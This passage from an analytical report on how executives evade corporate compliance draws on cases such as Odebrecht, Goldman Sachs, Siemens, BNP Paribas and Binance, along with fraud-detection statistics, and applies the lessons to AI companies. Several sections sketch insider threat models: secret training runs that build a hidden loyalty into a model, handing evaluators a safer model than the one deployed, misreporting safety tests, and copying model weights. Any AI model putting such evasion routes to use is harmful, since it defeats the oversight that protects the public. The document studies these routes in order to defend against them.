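By the end of 2024, countries in the convention had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions through administrative and civil proceedings. These newer totals are not broken down by rank, so they can't be used to check the 2014 percentages.

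In the newer data, new criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024. Much of the overall increase since 2021 came from action against companies, which the OECD links to wider use of settlements. If that continues, it may become harder to learn what particular executives did, because a company can settle without any of its leaders standing trial.

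### Odebrecht's department for bribes

Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction group, pleaded guilty in a federal court in New York in December 2016 and admitted paying about $788 million in bribes in twelve countries since 2001. From about 2006, a dedicated department called the Division of Structured Operations handled the payments. It had its own payment software and messaging system, both outside the group's normal accounts and email. Its staff used code names for the recipients and moved the money through several layers of offshore companies.

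The group's ordinary approvals and audits could cover only transactions that went through its ordinary accounts. Accountants never saw a record of the bribes, so nobody had to deceive them about any particular one. The division reported to top management, which approved the payments, so a worried employee could not usefully complain up the chain of command.

Brazilian police and prosecutors uncovered the scheme from outside the company. They were investigating a money-laundering ring, which led them to contracts at Petrobras, the state oil company. Police arrested Marcelo Odebrecht, the chief executive, in June 2015. A judge sentenced him the next year to more than 19 years in prison, a term he later reduced by cooperating. Odebrecht and its petrochemical subsidiary Braskem agreed to pay at least $3.5 billion to authorities in Brazil, the United States and Switzerland. In 2024 a justice of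 Brazil's Supreme Court annulled the proceedings against Marcelo Odebrecht because of misconduct by the original judge and prosecutors, but left his cooperation agreement in place. The company's own admissions in New York do not depend on his conviction.

The closest parallel at an AI company would be a training run on computers that the reviewers do not know about. Such a run could produce a model with a secret loyalty, or a powerful model that a few people use privately.

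However, even a separate channel has to use something the company pays for. At Odebrecht this was money, and at an AI company it would be computing time. An internal auditor could compare the total computing capacity the company buys with the training runs its reviewers have on record, and ask what any unaccounted-for capacity was used for. The auditor would need the suppliers' bills, since an executive who can hide a training run may also be able to edit the company's list of runs.

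### Goldman Sachs and the question put to the wrong person

Executives at Goldman Sachs, the US investment bank, got round compliance without a hidden department. In 2012 and 2013 the bank arranged three bond sales that raised $6.5 billion for 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, and earned Goldman about $600 million. In its October 2020 settlement, Goldman accepted that the deals had involved more than $1 billion in bribes to officials in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi, with the financier Low Taek Jho as the go-between.

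Goldman had serious controls. Its compliance staff and an in-house intelligence unit had already refused to take Low as a private client because they could not establish where his wealth came from. When the bond deals came up for approval, reviewers suspected he was involved and asked the bankers in charge. Tim Leissner, the partner leading the business, told them Low was not involved. The reviewers accepted his answer without further checks, such as searching the bankers' email, and the committees approved all three deals.

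The affair became public in 2015, when journalists published leaked documents. Leissner pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to two years in prison in 2025. A jury convicted his colleague Roger Ng, who received a ten-year sentence. Goldman's Malaysian subsidiary pleaded guilty, and the group agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion to authorities in several countries.

Leissner, a fairly senior banker with no authority over the people reviewing his deals, defeated a well-staffed review by lying. The reviewers had the right suspicion and the power to refuse, but they asked only Leissner, who had the strongest reason to lie, and did not look further. Doing so was within their power and would have taken little effort.

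A release review at an AI company has the same weakness if its members learn about safety tests only from the leader who wants to release the model. They would be better protected if they could read the raw results and have someone else repeat a test. The disputed exemption from OpenAI's deployment safety board also depended on an executive's word.

### Warnings that reached the top at Siemens and BNP Paribas

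Siemens, the German engineering group, had a compliance department, outside auditors and a rule that two people must sign for payments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission still counted at least 4,283 corrupt payments made between 2001 and 2007, worth about $1.4 billion. Some managers signed sticky notes attached to the approval forms instead of the forms themselves, so the signatures were there when payments were processed but could be removed before an audit.

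The controls produced a warning in 2003, when the outside auditors noticed that employees of the telecommunications division had taken more than €4 million in cash to Nigeria. A company lawyer investigated for a day, reported that the employees had admitted this was not an isolated event, and warned of possible crimes. The chief financial officer reviewed the report, but the company disciplined nobody and did not investigate further. Neither the full managing board nor the audit committee received the report.

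The payments continued until German police searched Siemens's offices in November 2006. Two years later, the company pleaded guilty in the United States to violating accounting and internal-control rules, and paid about $1.6 billion there and in Germany. *Co-ordinated Sanctioning in Foreign Bribery Cases* (law.anticor.world, 2026) cites an OECD finding that this was the first time two countries had announced parallel resolutions of a transnational bribery case. Heinrich von Pierer, a former chief executive, denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2009 to pay Siemens €5 million to settle its claims against him.

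It is unclear whether the finance chief wanted to protect the bribery or just did not want to deal with it. The managers who used sticky notes are clearer examples of deliberate evaders, because they must have chosen to sign that way, but the effect on the company was much the same. In a similar case in the OECD study, internal auditors reported signs of corruption and recommended an investigation, but the chief executive did not respond. Someone eventually leaked information to the press.

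Senior managers at the French bank BNP Paribas overruled compliance staff. In June 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to violating US sanctions and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Staff left sanctioned customers' names out of payment messages and routed Sudanese business through other banks so that US systems would not detect it.

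A senior compliance officer at BNP wrote in 2005 that using these other banks amounted to circumventing the US embargo. That September, compliance staff arranged a meeting in Geneva to raise their concerns about Sudan with the bank's top management. According to the New York financial regulator's settlement with BNP, the group's chief operating officer dismissed the concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

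The regulator required the bank to part with 13 employees, including the chief operating officer, but US prosecutors charged no individual. Compliance staff at BNP noticed the problem and reported it to someone who had the power to stop it but decided not to, so better monitoring would have made no difference.

The request for no minutes matters most for AI companies. A chief executive there may be entitled to overrule safety staff, but doing so becomes evasion when he or she also keeps their objection from the directors. Anthropic's directors receive employees' comments on each Risk Report through the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It would be safer if employees could submit comments to a system that the directors read directly.

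### Binance and the compliance chief who took part

A US court found that Samuel Lim, the head of compliance at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was himself one of the evaders. The findings appear in the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which settled a case that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, brought against Lim. He neither admitted nor denied them.

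Binance hired Lim in April 2018 as its first chief compliance officer, and he stayed in the post until at least January 2022. The company was offering Americans financial products that required registration in the United States, which it did not have. For about two years it did nothing to keep American customers off its platform. In June 2019 it introduced identity checks and other controls, which the court called superficial. The court found that Lim, the chief executive Changpeng Zhao and the company deliberately let American customers get round them:

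1. Binance built workarounds and exceptions into the controls.
2. Its staff, often at Lim's direction, helped important American customers open "new" accounts with new identity documents.
3. Senior managers directed some large traders to open accounts in the names of newly formed shell companies, although the people who controlled the trading were in the United States.
4. Lim told staff to discuss American customers on messaging apps set to delete messages automatically.
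5. He assured a US state regulator that Binance carried out checks on its customers. Months later he acknowledged in writing that it did not screen for money laundering.

Binance used the new accounts to reclassify American customers. It kept its rule against serving them but changed how they were labeled, so its records could show compliance while they kept trading. A check that looked only for accounts marked as American would have found few.

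According to the CFTC (2023), Lim helped to undermine internal controls as part of Binance's effort to keep lucrative American customers. Merrick Garland, then US attorney general, quoted a September 2019 chat message in which Zhao wrote that Binance would not have grown so large if it had blocked Americans from the start. Zhao added that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission" (*Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty*).

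In November 2023 Zhao pleaded guilty to causing Binance to fail to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program, a narrower offense than the conduct in the CFTC's case. Binance pleaded guilty to several charges, including sanctions violations, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accept an independent monitor (Department of Justice, *United States v. Changpeng Zhao*). In the CFTC's case, a court ordered Zhao personally to pay a $150 million penalty (CFTC, 2023). Under the proposed settlement with the CFTC, Lim would pay $1.5 million. Zhao stepped down as chief executive, served four months in prison and received a presidential pardon in October 2025.

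A compliance chief who takes part in the evasion does more damage than one who is weak or absent. He knows which checks outsiders will look for, and regulators tend to believe him. He is also normally the person to whom employees report suspicions, so those who report the evasion are telling someone involved in it. Internal audit could in principle catch him, but only if it reports to directors the chief executive does not control.

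Many AI companies could have the same problem, because they give one officer a lot of responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an example, though nothing suggests that anyone has abused the post. If such an officer and the chief executive evaded the rules together, requiring two approvals would provide no protection, and employees would need somewhere else to take their concerns.

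### The investigators who left Binance

In February 2026, *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2026) reported, based on internal documents and anonymous sources, that Binance had dismissed at least five internal investigators, starting in late 2025. The company was supposed to have reformed by 2026. It had a new chief executive, Richard Teng, and a new chief compliance officer, Noah Perlman, a former US prosecutor. In November 2024 it had announced plans to expand its compliance staff by 34%, to 645 people.

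The investigators had reported internally that entities tied to Iran received more than $1 billion through the exchange between March 2024 and August 2025. Several of the investigators held leadership posts, and at least three came from law enforcement. Schwartz and Weiss could not determine the exact reason for the dismissals.

The Block's *Binance denies firing investigators over reported $1.7 billion crypto flows to Iran* (2026) summarises details that other newspapers soon added. The New York Times reported that the transfers totalled about $1.7 billion and came from two Binance accounts, and that the investigators had presented their findings to Teng and Perlman. It also reported that shortly after the investigators reported the transfers, Binance disciplined at least four of them for allegedly mishandling confidential client data. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had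 dismantled the investigation within weeks of Zhao's pardon.

Binance denies dismissing anyone for raising compliance concerns. According to Finance Magnates' *Binance Rejects Claims of Compliance Retaliation, Points to Data Breach Fallout*, the company attributes the departures to breaches of its data-protection and confidentiality rules. Binance also says an internal review found no evidence that it had violated sanctions laws in these transactions. It says it detected and reported the suspicious activity itself, which it regards as proof that its controls work. Teng has said that Binance continued the investigation after the investigators left, completed it, removed the entities concerned and cooperated with law enforcement.

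The evidence that large sums reached Iran through Binance grew stronger in September 2026, when the US Justice Department said companies had used the exchange to send $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). That doesn't establish that Binance or its executives broke the law, because a customer can misuse an exchange without the exchange's knowledge.

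The other claim, that Binance punished people for finding the transfers, remains unproven. The timing is suspicious, but Binance's explanation could be true, since sanctions investigators handle confidential client data every day and some may break the rules on sharing it. For the same reason, a company that wanted to remove an investigator could probably find a breach. Outsiders could judge better if they knew whether Binance had punished similar breaches as severely when the employee had not reported anything embarrassing.

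Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), asked Binance in February for its records on the transfers and the dismissals. Binance replied in March without supplying them. In a second letter, on April 1, Blumenthal used that reply to question how quickly the company had acted. By his account, Binance took two months to answer law enforcement requests about one partner, Hexa Whale, and two more to remove it, and it took at least five months after a warning to remove another, Blessed Trust. He also asked whether Binance had ever disciplined compliance staff who gave information to law enforcement or management.

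By Binance's account, its compliance function found a serious problem and dealt with it, though slowly. But if the former investigators are right, executives could still get rid of the people who noticed the problem, despite a monitor and hundreds of compliance staff. AI companies should take this second possibility seriously, because security staff who investigate a leader's access to model weights will also handle confidential information, which the leader may be able to accuse them of misusing.

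### AI servers diverted to China

The most prominent case involving AI hardware had not reached a verdict on its most senior defendant by October 2026. In March a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, and two other people connected with the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Super Micro is an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's AI chips. Prosecutors accused the three of helping to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of US technology to China in violation of export controls. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that Super Micro suspended them after the charges.

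A court filing on October 9 disclosed that Sun, a contractor, had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish that Liaw took part.

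According to Choudhury, prosecutors say the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. A physical inspection is usually stronger evidence than a manager's assurance, which is the kind of answer Goldman's reviewers accepted, but it helps only if the inspector can tell a real server from a substitute.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to China. They included one person from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). These are also allegations, and if those charged were junior employees, the case would provide little evidence about the control of senior insiders.

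Export cases make the theft of model weights look easier to detect than it is. Servers have serial numbers and shipping records, and an inspector can visit the building where they are supposed to be. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

The alleged deception of the inspector has a closer parallel in model evaluation. A company could give an outside evaluator a safer version of a model than the one it plans to deploy, so the results would be accurate for the wrong model. To prevent this, someone outside the product team could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code calculated from its weights, and compare it with the deployed model's fingerprint. Legitimate late changes would also alter the fingerprint, so the company would have to explain each mismatch or repeat the tests.

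### Five ways round a control

The cases differ in how much power the evader needed. Leissner only had to lie convincingly, whereas Odebrecht's leaders needed a department, a budget and staff who kept quiet for years. This suggests that AI companies should guard against evasion by other senior staff as well as the chief executive. A research director who controls what reviewers learn about a model could evade a release review even without the power to fire the reviewers.

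The compliance function did not stop the main scheme at any of the five companies that settled or pleaded guilty. Police, prosecutors, regulators or journalists exposed the conduct, often years after it began. These cases show that having trained staff, written rules and required signatures is poor evidence that a company can restrain its leaders. They cannot show that compliance functions usually fail, because they are all cases in which the controls had already failed.

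Most of the schemes combined several methods. Binance relabelled its customers with the help of its compliance chief, and Siemens managers disguised their approvals and ignored a warning. The table lists each method with its clearest example and the most similar act at an AI company.

| Route | Clearest example | Similar act at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | Odebrecht's bribery department, with its own payment and messaging systems | Building a secret loyalty into a model in a training run that reviewers do not know about |
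| Withheld information | Leissner's denial at Goldman Sachs that Low was involved | Misreporting test results to the people who must approve a release |
| Reclassification | Binance's new accounts for American customers | Calling a new model a minor update so that it needs no release review |
| Captured officer | Binance's chief compliance officer, according to the court's findings | A security chief approving an executive's unauthorised copy of the model weights |
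| Overruled warning | BNP Paribas's unminuted meeting about Sudan | Releasing a model over safety staff's objections and keeping those objections from the board |

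## How often wrongdoing by senior people is detected, and how soon

The schemes at Odebrecht, Siemens and Binance were discovered, but many others may not have been. Economists have estimated how much securities fraud at large American companies goes undetected, by studying what happened after a big accounting firm collapsed.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

The scandal at Enron, an energy company, destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had been one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001. These companies all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to search the books for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for the next Enron.

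Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this episode to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Their argument has four steps:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients committed fraud as often as other companies did.
2. After it, the extra scrutiny revealed all the fraud already under way at Andersen's former clients.
3. The share of former clients exposed is therefore the true rate of fraud, and by step 1 it is the true rate at other companies as well.
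4. Other companies faced only normal scrutiny. Dividing the share exposed there by the share exposed among former Andersen clients gives the chance that normal scrutiny reveals a fraud.

If fraud were found at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies, normal scrutiny would have caught one fraud in three.

The study's data covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The people who started these frauds could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it could expose the frauds but not deter them. The researchers repeated the calculation with four measures of misconduct.

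| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the US securities regulator | 59 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate, 33%, combines the first two rows because new auditors were most likely to find the kinds of misconduct in those rows. The 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 45%. The lawsuits also cover matters an auditor would probably miss. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that some of its revenue came from illegal price fixing.

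The detection rate also gives an estimate of how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a lawsuit. If only a third of frauds come to light, the true figure is about 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. By the looser standard of corrected accounts, 41% of companies were misreporting in an average year, though Dyck and colleagues don't regard all of this misreporting as serious.

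Two thirds is a lower bound on the share of frauds that stay hidden, because step 2 optimistically assumes that the extra scrutiny revealed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If it revealed only 80% of them, the true detection rate would be 80% of 33%, or about 27%, and 73% of frauds would have stayed hidden. Auditors and regulators probably also looked harder at every other company after Enron, which would make normal detection look better than it was and the hidden share look smaller. The bound doesn't account for sampling error, and the confidence interval for the hidden share runs from 55% to 76%.

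A more serious possible error is in step 1. If Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, more of them would have been exposed for that reason alone, and the method would exaggerate hidden fraud elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues used data from 1998–2000 to compare Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures, four based on misconduct that later came to light and four on statistical warning signs in the accounts. Andersen's clients looked no worse on any of them.

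The researchers also repeated the test for 2004–2006, when the special attention should have faded. The gap between the groups had largely disappeared for corrected accounts and for the regulator's cases. The rate of shareholder lawsuits at companies that had never used Andersen was still only 63% of the rate at its former clients, but with 53 cases this could easily be chance. The later results also help to answer another objection, that the scrutiny only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If so, other companies would have caught up after 2003, and there is no clear sign that they did.

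The one-third figure is not settled. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, put the detection rate at one quarter and estimated that one in seven large companies was engaged in fraud.

A rival estimate is far lower. *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) estimates that regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of the companies that start misreporting in ways regulators could punish. The estimate relies on statistical models trained on past enforcement cases, which put the share of listed companies misreporting in this way at 22.3% in an average year. The average violation lasted 3.1 years, so about 7.2% of companies started one each year.

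The two results conflict less than they seem to. Alawadhi and colleagues counted penalties from regulators, while Dyck and colleagues counted any exposure that met one of their definitions, and many exposed companies never face a regulator's penalty. The lower figure also depends on a model whose only examples of misreporting come from companies that regulators caught. One third is probably closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

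Neither study was designed to measure the conduct of senior insiders. Falsifying a large company's accounts usually requires help from someone senior, but Dyck and colleagues did not record who was responsible. They also could not establish intent, because the companies settled the lawsuits before a verdict. Some of the cases may therefore involve mistakes or corner-cutting. People have less reason to hide these, so the detection rate for deliberate evasion may be lower.

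"Detected" here also means that the public or a regulator eventually found out. If a colleague noticed the fraud and kept quiet, it counts as undetected. The figure therefore reflects how often knowledge of wrongdoing gets out more than how often someone notices it, and it doesn't measure whether the knowledge gets out in time.

### How long frauds last at each rank

The best figures on timing come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the professional body for fraud investigators. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the ACFE asked its members to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It used only cases where the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who the perpetrator was. That left 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, 43% of them in the United States and Canada.

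| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | 8 months | $50,000 | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | 14 months | $125,000 | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | 23 months | $475,000 | $20,700 |

A typical fraud by an owner or executive cost more than nine times as much as one by an ordinary employee. It lasted almost three times as long and caused losses more than three times as fast, so catching executives as quickly as employees would remove only part of the difference in cost.

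The ACFE cases are better evidence about deliberate evaders than the Andersen study. ACFE defines occupational fraud as the deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, and the perpetrators tried to conceal it in all but 11% of the cases. But the definition leaves out an executive who breaks a safety rule to help the company beat its competitors. Colleagues who would report a thief might hesitate to report that executive, especially if they own shares in the company.

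The durations are biased in both directions. ACFE could include only detected frauds, and undetected ones may already have lasted longer. But each examiner described their largest case, and losses grow with time, so the sample probably contains too many long frauds.

Rank may not explain the whole gap between 8 and 23 months, because executives also commit different kinds of fraud. False financial statements featured in 20% of cases from executive and upper management departments, against 6% of all cases, and these frauds lasted a median of 24 months across all ranks. The top category also includes owners of small businesses, who may have no compliance staff. Still, ACFE found the same pattern in earlier editions, and we would expect it if people with authority over the checkers are harder to catch.

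About half the frauds involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more, but the median duration was, surprisingly, 12 months in all three groups. Accomplices seem to help people steal faster without helping them hide for longer. Perhaps the risk that an accomplice talks cancels out the benefit of having someone to approve false documents. Or well-organised groups may hide for longer and be missing from the sample because nobody has caught them.

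The finding gives only limited support to rules at AI companies that require two people to approve an action. Such a rule may prevent the act, because an evader must recruit or deceive a colleague. But if the evader succeeds, ACFE's figures give no reason to think the larger conspiracy will be discovered sooner.

### Who finds out

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, far more than internal audit (15%) or managers' reviews (13%). Employees provided 55% of the tips, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers, suppliers and competitors. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds, and tips from outsiders about 15%.

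In the OECD study of 427 sanctions for foreign bribery, companies or individuals had reported themselves in 31% of cases. Police, customs and similar agencies started 13%, and requests for legal help between countries led to another 13%. The media prompted 5%, and whistleblowers who went straight to the authorities 2%. The source was unknown in 29% of cases, so any of the other shares could be too low.

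For 137 cases, the OECD also examined how the self-reporting companies had learned of the bribery:

- internal audit, 31%;
- checks on a company during a merger or takeover, 28%;
- whistleblowers, 17%;
- unknown, 16%;
- other sources, such as staff training or checks before a stock market listing, the rest.

Whistleblowers therefore prompted about 7% of all the bribery cases, whether they went to the authorities or told a company that then reported itself. Tips are probably rarer than in ACFE's data because nobody close to a bribe has an obvious reason to complain, since the official gets money and the company gets a contract. If an embezzler's theft leaves a supplier unpaid, the supplier will soon complain.

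When bribery was discovered through a merger, the people who found it worked for the buyer, so the target's executives could not dismiss them, cut their budget or tell them to stop. The buyer also had a strong financial reason to look, since it might otherwise inherit the fine. Internal auditors found slightly more of the self-reported bribery than buyers did, but they depended on their own company's leaders to pass the finding on.

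Self-reporting is weak evidence that companies can police their own leaders. A chief executive who ordered the bribes is unlikely to report them, and if nobody else reports them either, the case will not appear in the data. The OECD also did not break these figures down by rank, so they don't show whether internal auditors caught chief executives or regional sales managers.

Punishment took much longer than discovery. The average time between the last criminal act and the sanction rose from 2.7 years in cases that ended in 2005 to 7.3 years in those that ended in 2013. This period includes investigations, negotiations and appeals, but not the years while the bribery continued.

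### The chance of discovery within six months

ACFE's medians can give a rough idea of how likely a company is to discover a fraud within a given time. The simplest assumption is a constant monthly rate, so that a fraud which has survived so far faces the same chance of discovery next month as it did in its first. If half of all frauds come to light within *m* months, the chance of discovery within *t* months is

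1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

The median time to discovery, *m*, is 23 months for an executive, so the chance of discovery within six months is 1 − 2^(−6/23), or about 17%. For an ordinary employee, the median is 8 months and the chance is about 41%.

| Time since the fraud began | Employee | Manager | Owner or executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 6 months | 41% | 26% | 17% |
| 12 months | 65% | 45% | 30% |
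| 24 months | 88% | 70% | 51% |

The assumption fits the overall data fairly well. If each rank had its own constant rate, about 30% of all frauds in the sample would have ended within six months and about 5% would have lasted more than five years. ACFE's figures are 33% and 5%. This doesn't prove that the rate is constant for executives, who are only a sixth of the sample. An executive's fraud could have a low risk of detection for years, then a higher one when a new finance chief arrives.

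More seriously, both medians come only from detected cases. The 17% is the chance that a fraud is discovered early, given that it is discovered at all. If only a third of frauds are ever discovered, as Dyck and colleagues estimate, the chance falls to about 5.5%. That calculation combines two studies of different offenses, so the exact number means little. But if many frauds are never discovered, the table greatly overstates an executive's risk of early discovery.

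According to the table, about 70% of the executive frauds that companies eventually discover are still hidden after a year. A company that deletes its access logs after 12 months would therefore start deleting the earliest evidence in most of these cases before anyone discovered the fraud.

### Whether AI companies would find out sooner

No study has measured how long misconduct by leaders of AI companies stays hidden, so any estimate has to be based on how AI companies differ from other companies.

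The best reason to expect faster detection at AI companies is that so much of the work leaves a digital record. In ACFE's study, frauds found by automated monitoring of transactions and data had lasted a median of 7 months, and those found by surveillance 6 months, compared with 12 months for frauds found through tips and 24 months for those the company learned about from the police. The median fraud lasted 9 months at organisations that actively monitored their data and 16 months at those that did not, although the organisations that monitored were probably better run in other ways too.

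AI should improve this kind of monitoring because it can read all of a large company's logs and messages, while human reviewers can read only a sample. Anthropic has said it plans to search its development records this way. Such a system is well suited to detecting unexplained transfers of model weights, because the files are large and few people have a legitimate reason to move them.

Monitoring has limits, however. The two automated methods together found only about 5% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, and the durations cover perpetrators of every rank, not just senior people. An executive may also have authority over the monitoring. Some evasions produce no unusual data, such as when a research director falsely tells the board that a worrying test result was a software error.

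Secrecy at AI companies is also likely to delay detection. Dividing sensitive work into compartments protects model weights from most employees, but it also leaves fewer employees who could notice that something is wrong. This matters because staff tips exposed about a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's study. A company could reduce the problem by opening every compartment to a few auditors who do not report to the research leadership.

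AI companies also have few outsiders who would notice the most dangerous acts. Customers who can complain about a false invoice would not know about a secret training run. A buyer's accountants who uncover bribery before a merger examine contracts and payments, and would not normally test a model for a secret loyalty. Short sellers and shareholders' lawyers would not normally do so either, because they look for misstatements that move a share price. Export violations are the exception, because they involve outside customers.

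Rapid model development can make wrongdoing harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. An evasion that lasted 23 months would span several generations of models. By then the company might have retired the model, moved the team to other work and deleted the raw test results. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of its planned date. But frequent releases also mean frequent tests, and a false result for one model may look odd when its successor does much worse on the same test. Repeated testing helps only if the people running the later tests can see the old results and are free to ask about the difference.

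AI companies could probably detect an unauthorised transfer of weights much faster than companies detected the frauds in the data, provided that the person who took the weights does not control the monitoring. Early detection seems less likely for false reports to the board or the hidden use of a powerful model inside the company. For those acts, 23 months is a reasonable starting estimate, but detection could take longer.

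### When discovery comes too late

ACFE's medians also give a rough chance of discovering an act before it does harm. If an executive builds a secret loyalty into a model that will not act on it for six months, the chance is 17%. If an executive gives the board a false test report and the company relies on it a month later, the chance is 3%. If an executive copies model weights in an hour, the chance is practically zero.

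The same formula can be used to calculate how much faster detection would have to be. For a 90% chance of discovering the disloyal model within six months, the median time to discovery would have to fall from 23 months to less than two. That is demanding but conceivable for a company that audits its models thoroughly. For a 90% chance of noticing a one-hour theft before it ends, the median would have to be about 18 minutes, and someone would still need the authority and courage to cut off an executive's access immediately. Requiring approval before the transfer is a much more realistic protection.

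Detection can deter people from evading a control even if it comes after the harm is done, because they care about the chance of ever being caught. Suppose an executive expects to gain the equivalent of $10 million and believes there is a one in three chance of eventual discovery. If the executive weighs the odds coolly, a penalty that feels worse than losing $30 million should deter the act. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to feel worse than losing $100 million.

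Delay weakens this deterrent. Most people worry less about a penalty seven years away than one next month, and an executive may expect to have left the company by then. Deterrence also fails against anyone who expects success to remove the threat of punishment. A leader who builds a secret loyalty into a model to seize power may assume that no independent prosecutor will be left to bring charges. A penalty will also do little to discourage someone who believes that giving the weights to another country is right.

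Once deterrence has failed, a company that discovers wrongdoing late can repair only some kinds of damage. It can correct a false report, withdraw a model or dismiss the person responsible, but stolen money is hard to get back. In ACFE's study, 56% of the victims recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. If someone has copied a model's weights, recovering one copy does not remove any others.

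Detecting a theft late is still better than never detecting it, because the company can then stop the same person from taking the next model, and governments can prepare for what the holder of the copy might do with it. Newer models will reduce the stolen model's commercial value, but they won't make it less dangerous, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon when it was stolen can still do so years later.

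## Paper programs and programs that work

The compliance programs at Siemens, Goldman Sachs and Binance could have looked sound to someone who only read the rules and counted the staff. Much of the law still relies on that kind of inspection, which gives companies a reason to build programs that look good from outside.

### How a paper program arises

An influential version of this argument comes from Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. It runs as follows:

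1. In many areas of US law, from pollution to workplace harassment, a company faces a lower penalty, or none, if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance program.
2. Judges and regulators usually examine the program after something has gone wrong. They can easily check whether the company had a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, but not how much misconduct these prevented.
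3. A company can therefore earn the lower penalty by copying the visible features of a good program.
4. If the misconduct is profitable, the company has little reason to do more.

A court may require little of an employer in a harassment case. In a case against a Tennessee state agency, a federal appeals court accepted that the employer had taken reasonable care because it had a policy, a complaint procedure that the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session. The court did not rely on evidence that any of these reduced harassment.

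Krawiec doesn't think most managers are cynical. Honest companies also have to adopt the standard features, because the law treats companies without them harshly when an employee commits a crime. The law is vague about what counts as effective, so lawyers, consultants and compliance staff fill in the details, and all of them benefit when companies do more compliance work. Some in the industry called the 1991 sentencing guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act".

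A paper program can also benefit an executive even when it hurts the company. Krawiec points out that managers may collect the gains from misconduct, such as a bonus, while shareholders pay most of the fines. Such an executive can approve a generous training budget, which makes the company look responsible, while keeping the investigations team too small to examine his own deals.

A control can also exist and run every day without achieving much. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) report in *Testing Compliance* that the US bank Wachovia adjusted its software for detecting money laundering to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month, because the bank had too few people to review more. The bank could still have truthfully told an inspector that it monitored its transactions. An AI company that uses software to search its access logs could make the same adjustment.

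The rules for AI companies create a similar incentive. California can fine a developer for violating the developer's own safety framework, so the developer has reason to promise steps it can easily document, such as holding a review, rather than results. Outside ratings of the frameworks, like SaferAI's, also measure what companies have written.

### Whether compliance programs reduce violations

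Krawiec found only three large studies that tested whether compliance programs like those described in the sentencing guidelines reduce lawbreaking, and none found that they did.

One study compared the conduct codes of 485 companies with the cases that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between the two. The most recent study, by Marie McKendall and two colleagues in 2002, examined violations of workplace safety law. It covered nearly every element in the guidelines and found no sign that they deterred violations. Companies with more of these elements had more willful and repeat violations, the kinds most likely to involve managers. McKendall and her colleagues speculated that some companies use their programs to hide management's part in deliberate lawbreaking or to reduce the penalty for it.

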